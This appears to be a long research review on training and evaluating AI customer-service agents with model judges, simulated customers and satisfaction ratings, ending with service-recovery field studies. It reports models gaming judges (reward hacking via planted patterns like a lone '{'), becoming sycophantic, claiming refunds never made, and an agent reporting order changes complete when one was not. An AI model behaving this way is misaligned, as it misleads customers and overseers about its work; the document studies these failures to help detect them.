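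Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using a judge as the only source of reward. They studied 14 faulty patterns, including a lone "{", "Thought process:" and bare claims that the answer is correct. On its own, the model produced only 19 cases of these patterns in 174,760 answers. So before the main training, they fine-tuned it on examples that contained the patterns at different rates, then measured how often it wrote each one. They recorded these frequencies before each run, so they could not have fitted the prediction to the result.

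Across 36 main runs with seven judges, Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that used it and that the judge accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs, and in each of them the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns only by the judge's false positive rate identified that pattern in just 6 of the 12 runs, and ranking them only by how often the model used them identified it in 2.

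A further test compared the two factors by planting only two patterns at a time. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, "Thought process:" was accepted 86 percent of the time and "{" 69 percent, but the model wrote "{" several times as often and exploited it first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in all six runs of this kind.

The more accurate of two closely related judges was easier to exploit. It graded 97.9 percent of normal answers correctly, compared with 93.3 percent for the other judge, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the other in only one. Newer judges aren't always safe either. Of two released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7 percent of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern more than 1.5 percent of the time.

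#### Hard problems

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. None happened on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The cause lies in the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of eight answers, and the method compares each answer's reward with the others in its group. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted answer gets an advantage of

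√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

which determines how strongly training reinforces it. When the judge accepts only one answer in eight, the advantage is 2.47. When it accepts six, each of them gets 0.54. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group with a reward, so it has a much stronger effect on the model. In these experiments, an accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

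#### Blocking one pattern

In four runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected one pattern. Blocking the pattern with the highest false positive rate did not change which one the model exploited first. When they blocked the pattern the model had exploited before, it switched to another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps out of 300. But exposure predicts only which pattern the model exploits first. Once a pattern fills most of the answers, another that the judge accepts even more often can replace it.

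#### From reference answers to service replies

The judges in both studies compared each answer with a correct reference answer, and Lyu and colleagues used only mathematics problems, so applying these results to service replies is an inference. The results also call for caution because the model in the exposure study exploited nothing unless the researchers had first planted the patterns, and because the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of one small model. However, Zhao and colleagues' run shows that a collapse can happen without planted patterns.

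Still, exposure may matter more in customer service than in mathematics. A language model rarely answers an equation with "{", but it often apologises, thanks the customer and offers more help. Suppose a system sends polite non-answers in 30 percent of cases and the judge accepts 20 percent of them, for an exposure of 0.06. Suppose it also claims refunds it never made in 2 percent of cases, and the judge, which has no access to the payment records, accepts all of them, for an exposure of 0.02. The polite non-answers earn three times as many rewards, so they would probably become common first. False claims might overtake them later because the judge accepts them more readily.

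The finding about hard problems probably applies here too. If an agent can pay most refunds, a polite non-answer that the judge wrongly scores highly has little advantage over the real fixes in its group. If the agent usually fails, perhaps because the refund needs records from another department, the non-answer may be the only reply that gets a reward. Training would then reinforce non-answers in the cases where customers most need help, and the system could start giving them in easy cases too.

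A company can measure its exposure to this problem before training. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled answers for each estimate, about 5 percent of the number generated in one training run. For service replies, someone would have to sort the sample by what the agent did. Some companies and researchers instead change the reward, by checking the claims in a reply or by adding penalties during training.

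### Politeness learned from a small judge

The clearest published case of a model becoming too polite when trained on a judge's scores is in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026). The model's task was to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Both the model and the judge were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The judge compared each predicted line with what the person had actually said. Its criteria, which did not include politeness, gave up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including the same information.

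The judge's scores rose steadily, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could write out its reasoning first. The model got worse by the other measures. The mean log-probability it gave to people's real lines (closer to zero is better) fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. Two people also compared 100 of its lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. The original model's lines had won 36.5 percent of these comparisons, but lines from the models trained on the judge's scores won none.

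Gandhi and colleagues found that the model wrote very long replies, repeated details the other speaker had just given, asked needless questions and sometimes listed several possible lines in parentheses. One published reply, from the version that reasons first, is full of repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. Several of these habits look like Reply A with padding. This is likely because a longer, more accommodating line has more chances to match something in the real one, so it earns more points even under a rubric that never mentions tone.

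When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the model learned others. This fits what happened when single patterns were blocked in the exposure study, and suggests that banning "I'm so sorry" from a service system's replies might only replace it with another courtesy.

They had also checked the judge before using it. Its scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, whose scores correlated above 0.5 with people's ratings on the same two criteria. This moderate correlation on ordinary replies was not enough to keep the training from going wrong.

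The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a better judge would have stopped these particular ones. But the model learned them by training against the small judge, so the comparison doesn't show what it would have learned from Opus, which was too expensive to train against. The study also measured how human a line sounded, not whether it helped anyone. It shows that training on a judge's score can accidentally make a model excessively courteous, but not how often this happens in customer service.

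### Whether warmth itself makes answers less reliable

In the refund example, warm fixes are as useful as plain ones, so the harm comes entirely from what the score leaves out. Some researchers argue that training for warmth also does harm of its own. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and tested them on facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

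The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Giving models a warm system prompt instead of retraining them had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The result on false beliefs is perhaps the most worrying for a service desk, because a customer who writes "I think the refund has already gone through" needs the agent to correct her if she's wrong.

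Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style to check whether fine-tuning in general caused the errors. The cold-trained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. The journal version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, and its abstract also uses "can".

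*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* disputes the cause. Its main addition is another control, in which models train on conversations from the same public collection with the original replies instead of warmer or colder rewrites. If these models also get worse, the cause may be the conversations themselves, which have little in common with the test questions. The experiment used 15,870 conversations and three models of about 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of correct answers on two of the experiment's 11 tests.

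| Model | Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Arithmetic | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | Factual recall | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 | Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 | Factual recall | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Factual recall | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Training on the original replies often did as much damage as training on the warm ones, or more. This is good evidence that simply comparing a model before and after warmth training overstates the harm from warmth. Warmth may still do some harm, since two of the three models lost more factual recall when trained on warm replies than on the original ones.

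A second experiment in the same paper used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version had only warm replies, while the other varied the tone by task, with direct replies for mathematics, firm ones for correcting users, professional ones for medicine and safety, and warm ones for emotional support. Most of the losses shrank, which supports the argument about mismatched data. But on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure to say something false, all three models scored lower with uniform warmth than with mixed tones, at 0.27 against 0.42, 0.22 against 0.51, and 0.55 against 0.62. Since both versions answered the same prompts, tone probably explains this difference.

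The two papers' controls also test slightly different things. A cold rewrite may improve a reply by making it more direct, which would make warmth look worse by comparison, while the original replies may have faults that would make warmth look better. The results suggest that warm replies don't have to be less reliable, but that training a model to be warm everywhere carries some risk, especially of making it less willing to contradict people. Cheung and Yang (2026) raise the same question about safety in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They found that warmth training made models easier to talk into harmful output, and they test whether the way the training data is built is responsible by pairing disagreeable users with warm replies that calm the situation.

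Most of this dispute concerns models that learn by copying examples, and Ibrahim and colleagues took care to preserve the content of theirs. Training on a score does not preserve content in this way, because the model writes its own replies and training reinforces whichever ones score well. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* includes one preliminary run of this kind. A judge scored Qwen2.5-7B's replies to people describing an emotional experience, mainly for empathy, with less weight on length and general quality. After 500 training steps, the model's empathy score on a separate test, graded by GPT-4o, rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Factual recall fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and honesty under pressure from 0.26 to 0.20, while arithmetic stayed at 0.87.

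This is the closest published test to rewarding a service agent for warmth, but it was a single run and included no tasks where the model had to do something for a customer. The general-quality term included a score for accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers, so a reply could earn that score by sounding accurate.

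## Satisfaction ratings compared with task success

A judge that receives only the customer service conversation also has nothing to check a reply against. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), all at Amazon, measured how often high ratings go to agents that have failed the customer.

### How the study worked

Bodhwani and colleagues copied a routine that many companies use to choose between versions of an agent. A simulated customer talks to each version, a model judge scores the transcripts, and the company keeps the version with the highest average score. The customers' requests came from 114 online shop tasks and 50 airline tasks in tau2-bench. The agents ran on language models from six companies, usually at two randomness settings, which gave 25 configurations and 3,691 usable transcripts.

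The benchmark's own check determined task success. For airline tasks, a program checks the final database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. Some shop tasks also include statements that a language model checks. A task still fails if the database is wrong, and the language model's check changed the result in only 4.5 percent of the cases where it applied.

Two kinds of model judge, here called the records judge and the shopper judge, scored the transcripts from 1 to 7. The records judge received the whole transcript, the tool calls and the customer's goal. Its rubric ranked company policy and task resolution above professionalism, and assigned low scores to polite agents that skipped required steps. The shopper judge received only the messages a customer would see. Its instructions were to play an ordinary online shopper and rate how the conversation felt.

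Three people also read 150 of the transcripts and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Like the shopper judge, they could not see the tool calls or the outcome. Their ratings agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Failed tasks among the satisfied ratings

The panel gave 40 conversations a rating of 5 or more, which the study counts as satisfied. The agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5 percent). The second row below is calculated from the study's other counts.

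| Panel's rating | Task failed | Task succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All 150 | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The 57.5 percent means little without the base rate in the last row, which is the share of failures among all 150 conversations. If the base rate had been 90 percent, 57.5 percent among the satisfied conversations would show that the panel was good at avoiding failures, but if it had been only 20 percent, the same figure would show that something about failed conversations attracted high ratings. Here the two shares are almost equal, so we would also expect about 23 failures in 40 transcripts drawn at random. Knowing that the panel was satisfied doesn't help to predict whether the agent did what the customer asked.

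The study also tests the panel's share, and those of several model judges, against a ceiling of 20 percent, and all of them far exceed it. This is a much weaker result, because 57 percent of all tasks failed and almost any way of choosing conversations would exceed 20 percent.

Satisfaction was still a poor indicator of success when measured on the full scale rather than with a cut-off, with a correlation of −0.147. The panel had also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and the correlations of those ratings with success ranged from −0.17 to 0.09. The five ratings mostly rose and fell together, so they amount to roughly one test of whether a pleasant conversation indicates success.

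Comparing a model judge's scores with people's satisfaction ratings would not have exposed the problem. Two model judges' scores correlated with the panel's satisfaction ratings at 0.85 and 0.83, about as well as the human raters agreed with one another. A company that validated its judge this way would have good evidence that the judge measures satisfaction, but might wrongly conclude that it also measures task success.

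### Judges with and without the records

On the full set of 3,691 transcripts, the base rate of failure was 40.2 percent. The two judges differed sharply.

| Judge | Share of accepted conversations that failed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper judge (messages only) | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Records judge (messages, goal and tool calls) | 20.0% | 0.73 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Conversations that the shopper judge accepted failed somewhat less often than average, so it has a little value as a filter, but its scores over the whole scale didn't separate successes from failures. Conversations that the records judge accepted failed half as often as average, though one in five still failed.

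Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's access to evidence matters more than the model's capability. Their comparison doesn't isolate access, because one judge also had to assess whether the agent resolved the task, while the other assessed how the conversation felt. A judge with the records and a rubric about feelings might do no better than the shopper judge. Records are still necessary for detecting a false claim like the one in Reply C.

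The records judge did much worse on the panel's 150 transcripts, where 30 of the 63 conversations it accepted had failed (47.6 percent), partly because this sample contained more failures. On the full set, the judge accepted 20 percent of the failed conversations and 53 percent of the successful ones. At those rates, it would have accepted about 17 of the panel's 86 failures and 34 of its 64 successes. The change in base rate therefore accounts for a rise from 20 to about 33 percent in the share of accepted conversations that had failed.

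The remaining rise came from a higher false positive rate. The judge accepted 35 percent of the failures in the panel's sample, while its acceptance of successes hardly changed, at 52 percent. The published averages for a separate set of 12 configurations of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, include the panel's ratings, so the panel's transcripts probably came from that set. This would likely explain the higher rate. Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately impaired four of the 12 configurations, and the other eight had similar success rates, from 62 to 68 percent. On the full set, a judge can avoid accepting many failures by giving low scores to weak models. With a single model, it more often has the harder task of distinguishing good conversations from bad ones by the same agent.

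In one of the study's examples, a customer asked an agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple V-neck. The agent reported that both changes were complete and the customer left happy, but one order was never changed. Twelve of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct. The records judge and the shopper judge both gave the conversation 7 out of 7, and the panel gave it 5.5. The tool calls showed the records judge everything the agent had done, but the judge still had to infer that something was missing.

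### A conversation that stopped too early

Ratings of the crippled configurations show what people notice when they read a transcript. Bodhwani and colleagues left the prompt and tools alone and changed only technical limits that a company could plausibly set wrong. Three of the four configurations had tight limits on the length of each output, which can cut off a confirmation or a tool call partway through. The panel gave these three average ratings between 2.7 and 3.1.

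The fourth configuration had a limit of six steps per conversation. A task at the shop requires the agent to identify the customer, find the order, make the change and confirm it, and six steps weren't enough for all of this. The configuration failed every task, yet the panel's average rating was 4.64, the second highest of all 12. The shopper judge gave it an average of 4.87, tied for the highest that judge gave any configuration. The records judge gave it 2.70, compared with 4.07 or more for each working configuration.

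Each configuration contributed only about a dozen transcripts to the panel's sample, so the exact order means little. The contrast is still plausible, because readers can see when a sentence breaks off but may not notice that a conversation ended before the agent did anything if every message is courteous and complete.

A program can catch this fault without a judge by checking whether each conversation ended normally. Among the 12 configurations, that check correlated slightly more strongly with task success (0.87) than the records judge did (0.80). It would be a poor substitute for the judge elsewhere, because 96.5 percent of the failures on the full set came from conversations that ended normally.

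### Choosing between agents

A judge that is often wrong about single conversations can still rank agents well, because many of its errors average out. Across the 25 configurations, the records judge's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with success rates, which ranged from 28 to 87 percent. When two configurations differed in success by at least 10 percentage points, it scored the worse one higher in under 1 percent of pairs. Even the shopper judge did so in only about 10 percent of those pairs. Satisfaction ratings can therefore still help distinguish a very good agent from a very bad one.

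Companies seldom need help with that choice. They usually compare a new version with a slightly older one, and the judge is much less reliable there. In the 87 pairs that differed by less than 10 points, the records judge preferred the worse configuration 31 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from random choice. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 12 to 50 percent. When agents are nearly equal, a judge's preference for certain wording is also more likely to decide the result.

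Averaging four judges left the error at 31 percent. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to the judges making the same mistakes, though by their own count all five scores were wrong on only four of the 60 close pairs where at least one was wrong. Some of the apparent errors may also lie in the success rates, most of which have a standard error of 3 or 4 points. The benchmark therefore can't show with confidence which of two agents is better when they succeed in 84 and 87 percent of tasks.

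One remedy did lower the judge's error rate, to 14.8 percent. It left two agents unranked if their scores differed by no more than the judge's sampling noise. It therefore ranked fewer than half of the close pairs, and the company would need another way to decide the rest.

#### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also be biased toward agents built on models from its own maker. Claude Opus 4.8 scored most agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. For example, if Opus scored other companies' agents 0.5 points higher on average than GPT-5.5 did, it would have scored Claude agents 1.25 points higher. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to bias in Opus, but a comparison of two judges can't show which one is biased, and GPT-5.5 might instead be too harsh on Claude agents.

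Both judges ranked three OpenAI agents highest despite the preference for Claude agents, although the most successful agent was a Claude model. A bonus of 0.75 points matters more where a company has a fixed pass mark. If the mark is 5, an agent that deserves 4.5 would pass only with a judge that adds the bonus.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it compares each of four judges with the average of the other three. After the scores were put on a common scale, every judge gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family. The advantage ranged from 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5 to 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. These advantages are small, and the judges still ranked the agents in broadly the same order.

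### How much the panel's result can support

With 23 failures in only 40 satisfied conversations, a standard 95 percent interval for the true failure rate runs from about 42 to 71 percent, so satisfied conversations could fail 15 points less often than average. The correlation is stronger evidence because it uses all 150 transcripts. Its approximate interval runs from −0.30 to 0.01, so a useful positive link is very unlikely in this sample.

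The model judges' results suggest a slightly weaker conclusion for satisfaction in general. In one check, Bodhwani and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the conversations the shopper judge accepted, 69.8 percent were failures with GPT-5.4 and 52.9 percent with Claude. Bodhwani and colleagues treat both results as confirmation because they are far above 20 percent. But the agents failed 79 and 68 percent of these tasks overall, respectively, so the accepted conversations failed less often than average in both cases. By the standard that makes the panel's result striking, the shopper judge's ratings carried some information.

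The panel's instructions probably weakened the link as well. The three people were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Their ratings are good evidence about tone and comfort, but a customer who fills in a survey may put more weight on the outcome, particularly if she has already checked her bank account.

Task success in this benchmark also isn't always what the customer wants. When a customer asks for something company policy forbids, such as a refund, the agent succeeds by refusing, which disappoints the customer even if the refusal is polite. An agent that pays the refund anyway pleases the customer but fails the task. Such cases would lower the correlation even if customers with legitimate requests could always tell whether they had been helped.

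The raters also hadn't made the requests themselves. The requests were synthetic, and language models played the customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and to rate the service straight afterwards. Whether the benchmark counted a task as successful was again largely unrelated to how people rated the quality. These people had taken part in the conversations, so the use of outside readers doesn't fully explain the GAUGE result. However, they were still acting and had no money of their own at stake.

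### Turning a simulated customer's feelings into reward

A simulated customer can also supply the reward for training, but it has no record of what the agent accomplished unless someone adds one. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used this approach at Tencent to train a model for emotional support. DeepSeek-V3 played a person with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.

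1. The model in training replies to the simulated person.
2. The simulator works out how the reply would make the person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message.
3. The conversation continues for up to 10 turns, and ends early if the score falls to 0.
4. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation.

Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because the simulator derives each change in emotion through explicit reasoning steps. But the reward is still a language model's estimate of a feeling, so a program can't verify it the way it can verify a refund by looking up the payment.

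Qwen2.5-7B improved from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 on a test of emotional support. The test also used DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated person by default, so the gain partly reflects how well the model had learned to score well with that simulator. Praise and deep empathy became much more common in its replies, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy), the model moved from well below zero to about +4.

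For emotional support this may be an improvement, since a sad friend often wants to be heard. The model did not necessarily lose its ability to help, since a model judge rated its suggestions as better than before, and the little advice it gave began to raise the simulated person's mood instead of lowering it. But the same reward would be risky at a service desk. If enough sympathy restores a simulated customer's mood, the model can get a high reward without giving the refund.

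How strict the simulated person was affected what the model learned, because a stricter person gives a weak model fewer successes to learn from. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with a stricter simulated person, who accepted 33 percent of its approaches instead of 52 percent. The model then scored only 66.4 on the original test, and a version that replied without first writing out its reasoning scored just 19.8.

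#### A limit on vouchers

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* applies a similar method to complaints about food deliveries at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The simulated customer gives a final satisfaction rating, and a model judge marks each turn for matters such as empathy and procedure. The agent can also issue vouchers, which the training method, called InteractCS-RL, treats as a cost. Before the usual rescaling, the reward for a turn is

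final satisfaction + turn mark − λ × (1 if the agent issues a voucher, otherwise 0)

During training, the number λ rises if more than 30 percent of conversations end up with a voucher and falls if fewer do. The adjustment also depends on past overspending and how quickly the rate is changing. Suppose a customer's satisfaction is 0.8 with a voucher and 0.6 without one, and the turn marks are equal. If λ is 0.1, offering the voucher brings 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is better than 0.6. If λ is 0.3, it brings only 0.5, so the agent does better to find another way to satisfy the customer.

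| Agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, harder test | Conversations with a voucher | Simulated customer's satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5% | 2.13 |
| Trained without a penalty for vouchers | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Trained with a fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Trained with the adjustable penalty | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The limit prevents the agent from raising satisfaction by handing out vouchers. Its effect was modest, since the agent trained without a penalty didn't hand out vouchers in every conversation and its customers were no happier. The trained agents' satisfaction scores differed by at most 0.22 points, about twice the standard deviation between test runs, which was 0.10 for the agent with the adjustable penalty.

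The penalty applies only to vouchers, so it doesn't discourage an apologetic reply like Reply A. That reply has to lose points elsewhere, for example when the turn judge gives it a zero for failing to move the case forward. Combining the penalty with the turn judge's scores may have worked reasonably well, because the trained agents also solved more tasks on tau2-bench, which checks task success independently of satisfaction. The 7B agent's success on shop tasks rose from 14.4 to 21.1 percent, and a 14B agent's success on airline tasks rose from 16 to 28 percent. So rewarding a simulated customer's satisfaction doesn't have to reduce task success, at least when it is combined with other rewards.

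### Compensation before the complaint is clear

An agent can improve a customer's mood with money as well as sympathy, and may do so before it knows what went wrong. Ng and colleagues built ServiceBench, a set of 2,500 complaints based on real exchanges between customers and companies on X. The agent starts with only some of the facts, and the simulated customer reveals more during the conversation. The agent may offer up to $200 in goodwill.

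Ng and colleagues recorded when each agent first offered compensation and how much of the customer's story it had heard by then.

| Agent | Made its first offer in its first reply | Average share of the story known at the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.6% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.8% | 26.0% |

Even DeepSeek, which waited longest of the three, usually made an offer by its second reply. Most agents offered more for more serious complaints, so they could recognise how bad a failure was. When Ng and colleagues gave agents the whole story at the start, the agents engaged more directly with the complaint and GPT-5, as judge, rated them higher. Without that information, conversations could stay polite and cooperative while the agent learned little and the case made little progress.

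Compensation is a real benefit, unlike an apology, but it may not be the remedy the customer needs. Someone who was charged £40 twice and accepts a £10 voucher is still £30 worse off. A simulated customer's acceptance can hide this. In the retail complaints, customers accepted Qwen's proposals 94 percent of the time and DeepSeek's 86 percent. But Qwen offered more money, about $42 on average against DeepSeek's $26, and the judge gave it a lower score for the treatment of the customer, the process and the outcome, 3.30 out of 5 against 3.68. A company that trained on acceptance alone would therefore favour Qwen, the worse agent by the judge's scores.

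Training can reduce the habit. Ng and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on selected good conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Its score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, and its average offer fell from about $86 to $45. But ServiceBench has no company databases or full policy manuals, so it can't test whether an agent does what it promises.

### How simulated customers differ from people

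All these rewards and ratings depend on simulated customers reacting roughly as people would. Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 participants with 31 simulated customers who had the same tasks and the same agent. They measured politeness, the amount of information per message, requests for clarification and reactions to mistakes, among other things. For each behaviour, the similarity score is

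2 × the smaller value / (the simulated value + the human value) × 100

If people thanked the agent in 20 percent of their messages and a simulated customer did so in 60 percent, the score would be 2 × 20 / 80 × 100, or 50. An overall index combines these scores with measures of how closely task outcomes and ratings matched. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated customer scored 76.0.

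The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where people would have objected. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. The simulated customers' ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1's overall score was too high by 18 percent of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a 1-to-5 scale. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

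A simulated customer who rarely objects does little to expose polite non-answers. GAUGE partly addresses this by giving its simulated customers six personalities, such as impatient, distracted or sceptical. Average task success fell from 47 percent with a single cooperative customer to 27 percent with these customers, so the cooperative customer had hidden many failures. But personality also affected the shopper judge's ratings. Satisfaction ratings for anxious and sceptical customers differed by 1.2 points out of 7, even though both had a success rate of 38 percent.

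In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers can be higher or lower than its rate with real people. They sorted tau-bench's retail tasks by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, then gave 18 of the tasks to real people. On tasks where GPT-4o had succeeded 60 percent of the time, it succeeded with 39 percent of American participants. On tasks where it had failed every time, it succeeded with 31 percent. Chance may explain part of the second result, since a task with a true success rate of 10 percent would produce five failures in a row 59 percent of the time.

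Measured task success also depends on which model simulates the customer. With the same agent, success on the full set of shop tasks was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. This 9-point difference is close to the 10-point threshold below which the records judge in GAUGE became unreliable, so a company that changed its simulator between two tests could mistake the higher score for a better agent.

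Simulated customers also represent some people better than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tests its agent only on simulated customers could therefore miss that it serves the second group worse.

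## How real customers respond to courtesy without a remedy

Real customers object to polite non-answers more than simulated customers do, but they don't always object. Some customers in Hong and Potteiger's study gave top ratings while their problems were still unsolved. People who have been let down often value an apology. How much an apology helps without a remedy depends on what researchers measure, and two field experiments with real customers reached opposite results.

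### What customers judge after a failure

Service recovery is what a company does to put things right after a failure. Ng and colleagues explain that researchers distinguish symbolic recovery, such as an apology, an explanation or respectful treatment, from utilitarian or material recovery, such as a refund, a repair or compensation. Reply A offers only symbolic recovery, while the recovery in Reply B is almost entirely material.

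Customers also judge three kinds of fairness:

- interactional fairness, or how the company treated them;
- procedural fairness, or how it handled the case, including how quickly;
- distributive fairness, or whether the outcome made up for what went wrong.

Smith, Bolton and Wagner (1999), in *A Model of Customer Satisfaction with Service Encounters Involving Failure and Recovery*, combined this idea of fairness with a theory of exchange, in which the customer loses something in a failure and gets something back in the recovery. They tested the result in a survey experiment that looked at the level of compensation, the speed of the response, whether there was an apology, and whether the company or the customer started the recovery. Compensation mainly affects the outcome, speed the process, and an apology the treatment. If the recovery should match the kind of loss, an apology is a better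 response to a rude employee than to a double charge.

A single satisfaction rating mixes these judgements. Ng and colleagues' model judge scores each kind of fairness from 1 to 5 and takes the plain average. A reply with 5 for treatment, 2 for process and 1 for outcome would get 2.7, so courtesy alone can't earn a high score if the judge scores the other two correctly. Real customers don't use a formula like this, and they often have to give their rating before they know the outcome.

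Later research gives no simple figure for what each part contributes. Nowak, Dahl and Peltier (2023), in *Mapping the Service-Failure Recovery Literature*, describe the field as expansive, complex and heterogeneous. Naseem, Dutta and Yaprak write in *Finding the Sweet Spots* that earlier studies show compensation improves customers' reactions after a failure, but that the best amount is unclear. Their own experiment, like many in this field, used vignettes, in which participants imagine themselves in a briefly described situation. People who imagine losing money may react differently from people who have lost it, so field experiments are more valuable.

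### An apology or five dollars at Uber

The largest of these experiments tested what riders did after a late trip. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, followed 1.5 million Uber riders in six large US markets in 2017. A trip counted as late if it was among the latest 5 percent for its city, compared with the arrival time the rider had seen when booking. This usually meant a delay of at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the trip, Uber sent an email that depended on the rider's randomly assigned group. There were eight groups, which combined four kinds of wording with either a $5 coupon for a future trip or no coupon:

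- no apology;
- a basic apology, which acknowledged that the trip took longer than estimated;
- a "status" apology, which admitted that the wrong estimate was Uber's fault;
- a "commitment" apology, which told riders that Uber was working hard to give them reliable arrival times.

Riders who received neither an apology nor a coupon served as the control group. Halperin and colleagues tracked spending for 84 days, subtracting the value of any coupon, so an $8 trip with a $5 coupon counted as $3. The table shows their estimates of the change in spending compared with the control group, adjusted for riders' past use of Uber and the place and time of the trip. The standard errors range from 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points.

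| Wording | No coupon, 7 days | No coupon, 84 days | $5 coupon, 7 days | $5 coupon, 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | Control | Control | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic | +0.7% | −0.9% | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Status | +0.6% | −0.6% | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Commitment | −0.2% | −1.4% | +0.8% | −0.6% |

After a week, the three apologies without a coupon made no clear difference. After 84 days, all three estimates were negative, and Halperin and colleagues report that the combined effect was significantly below zero. The coupon worked about as well on its own as with a basic or status apology.

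In the first week, the difference between an apology and a coupon was smaller than the paper's summary, "money speaks louder than words", might suggest. Before adjustment, average spending that week was $45.75 for riders who got only an apology, $45.74 for those who got only a coupon, and $45.42 for the control group. The adjusted estimates differ partly because riders who joined Uber during the experiment were not spread quite evenly across the groups. The adjusted estimates also use the logarithm of spending, which gives more weight to changes among people who spend little. The coupon brought slightly more people back. Within a week, 68.0 percent of riders with only a coupon took another trip, compared with 67.4 percent of the control group and 67.2 percent of those with only an apology. By day 84, the gap in adjusted spending between a coupon alone and a basic apology alone was 1.7 percentage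 points, about three times its standard error.

All these effects are small. In a separate analysis, riders who had a very late trip later spent 5 to 10 percent less than similar riders whose trips were on time, so even the coupon probably recovered only a fraction of the lost spending.

#### Why cheap words may carry little information

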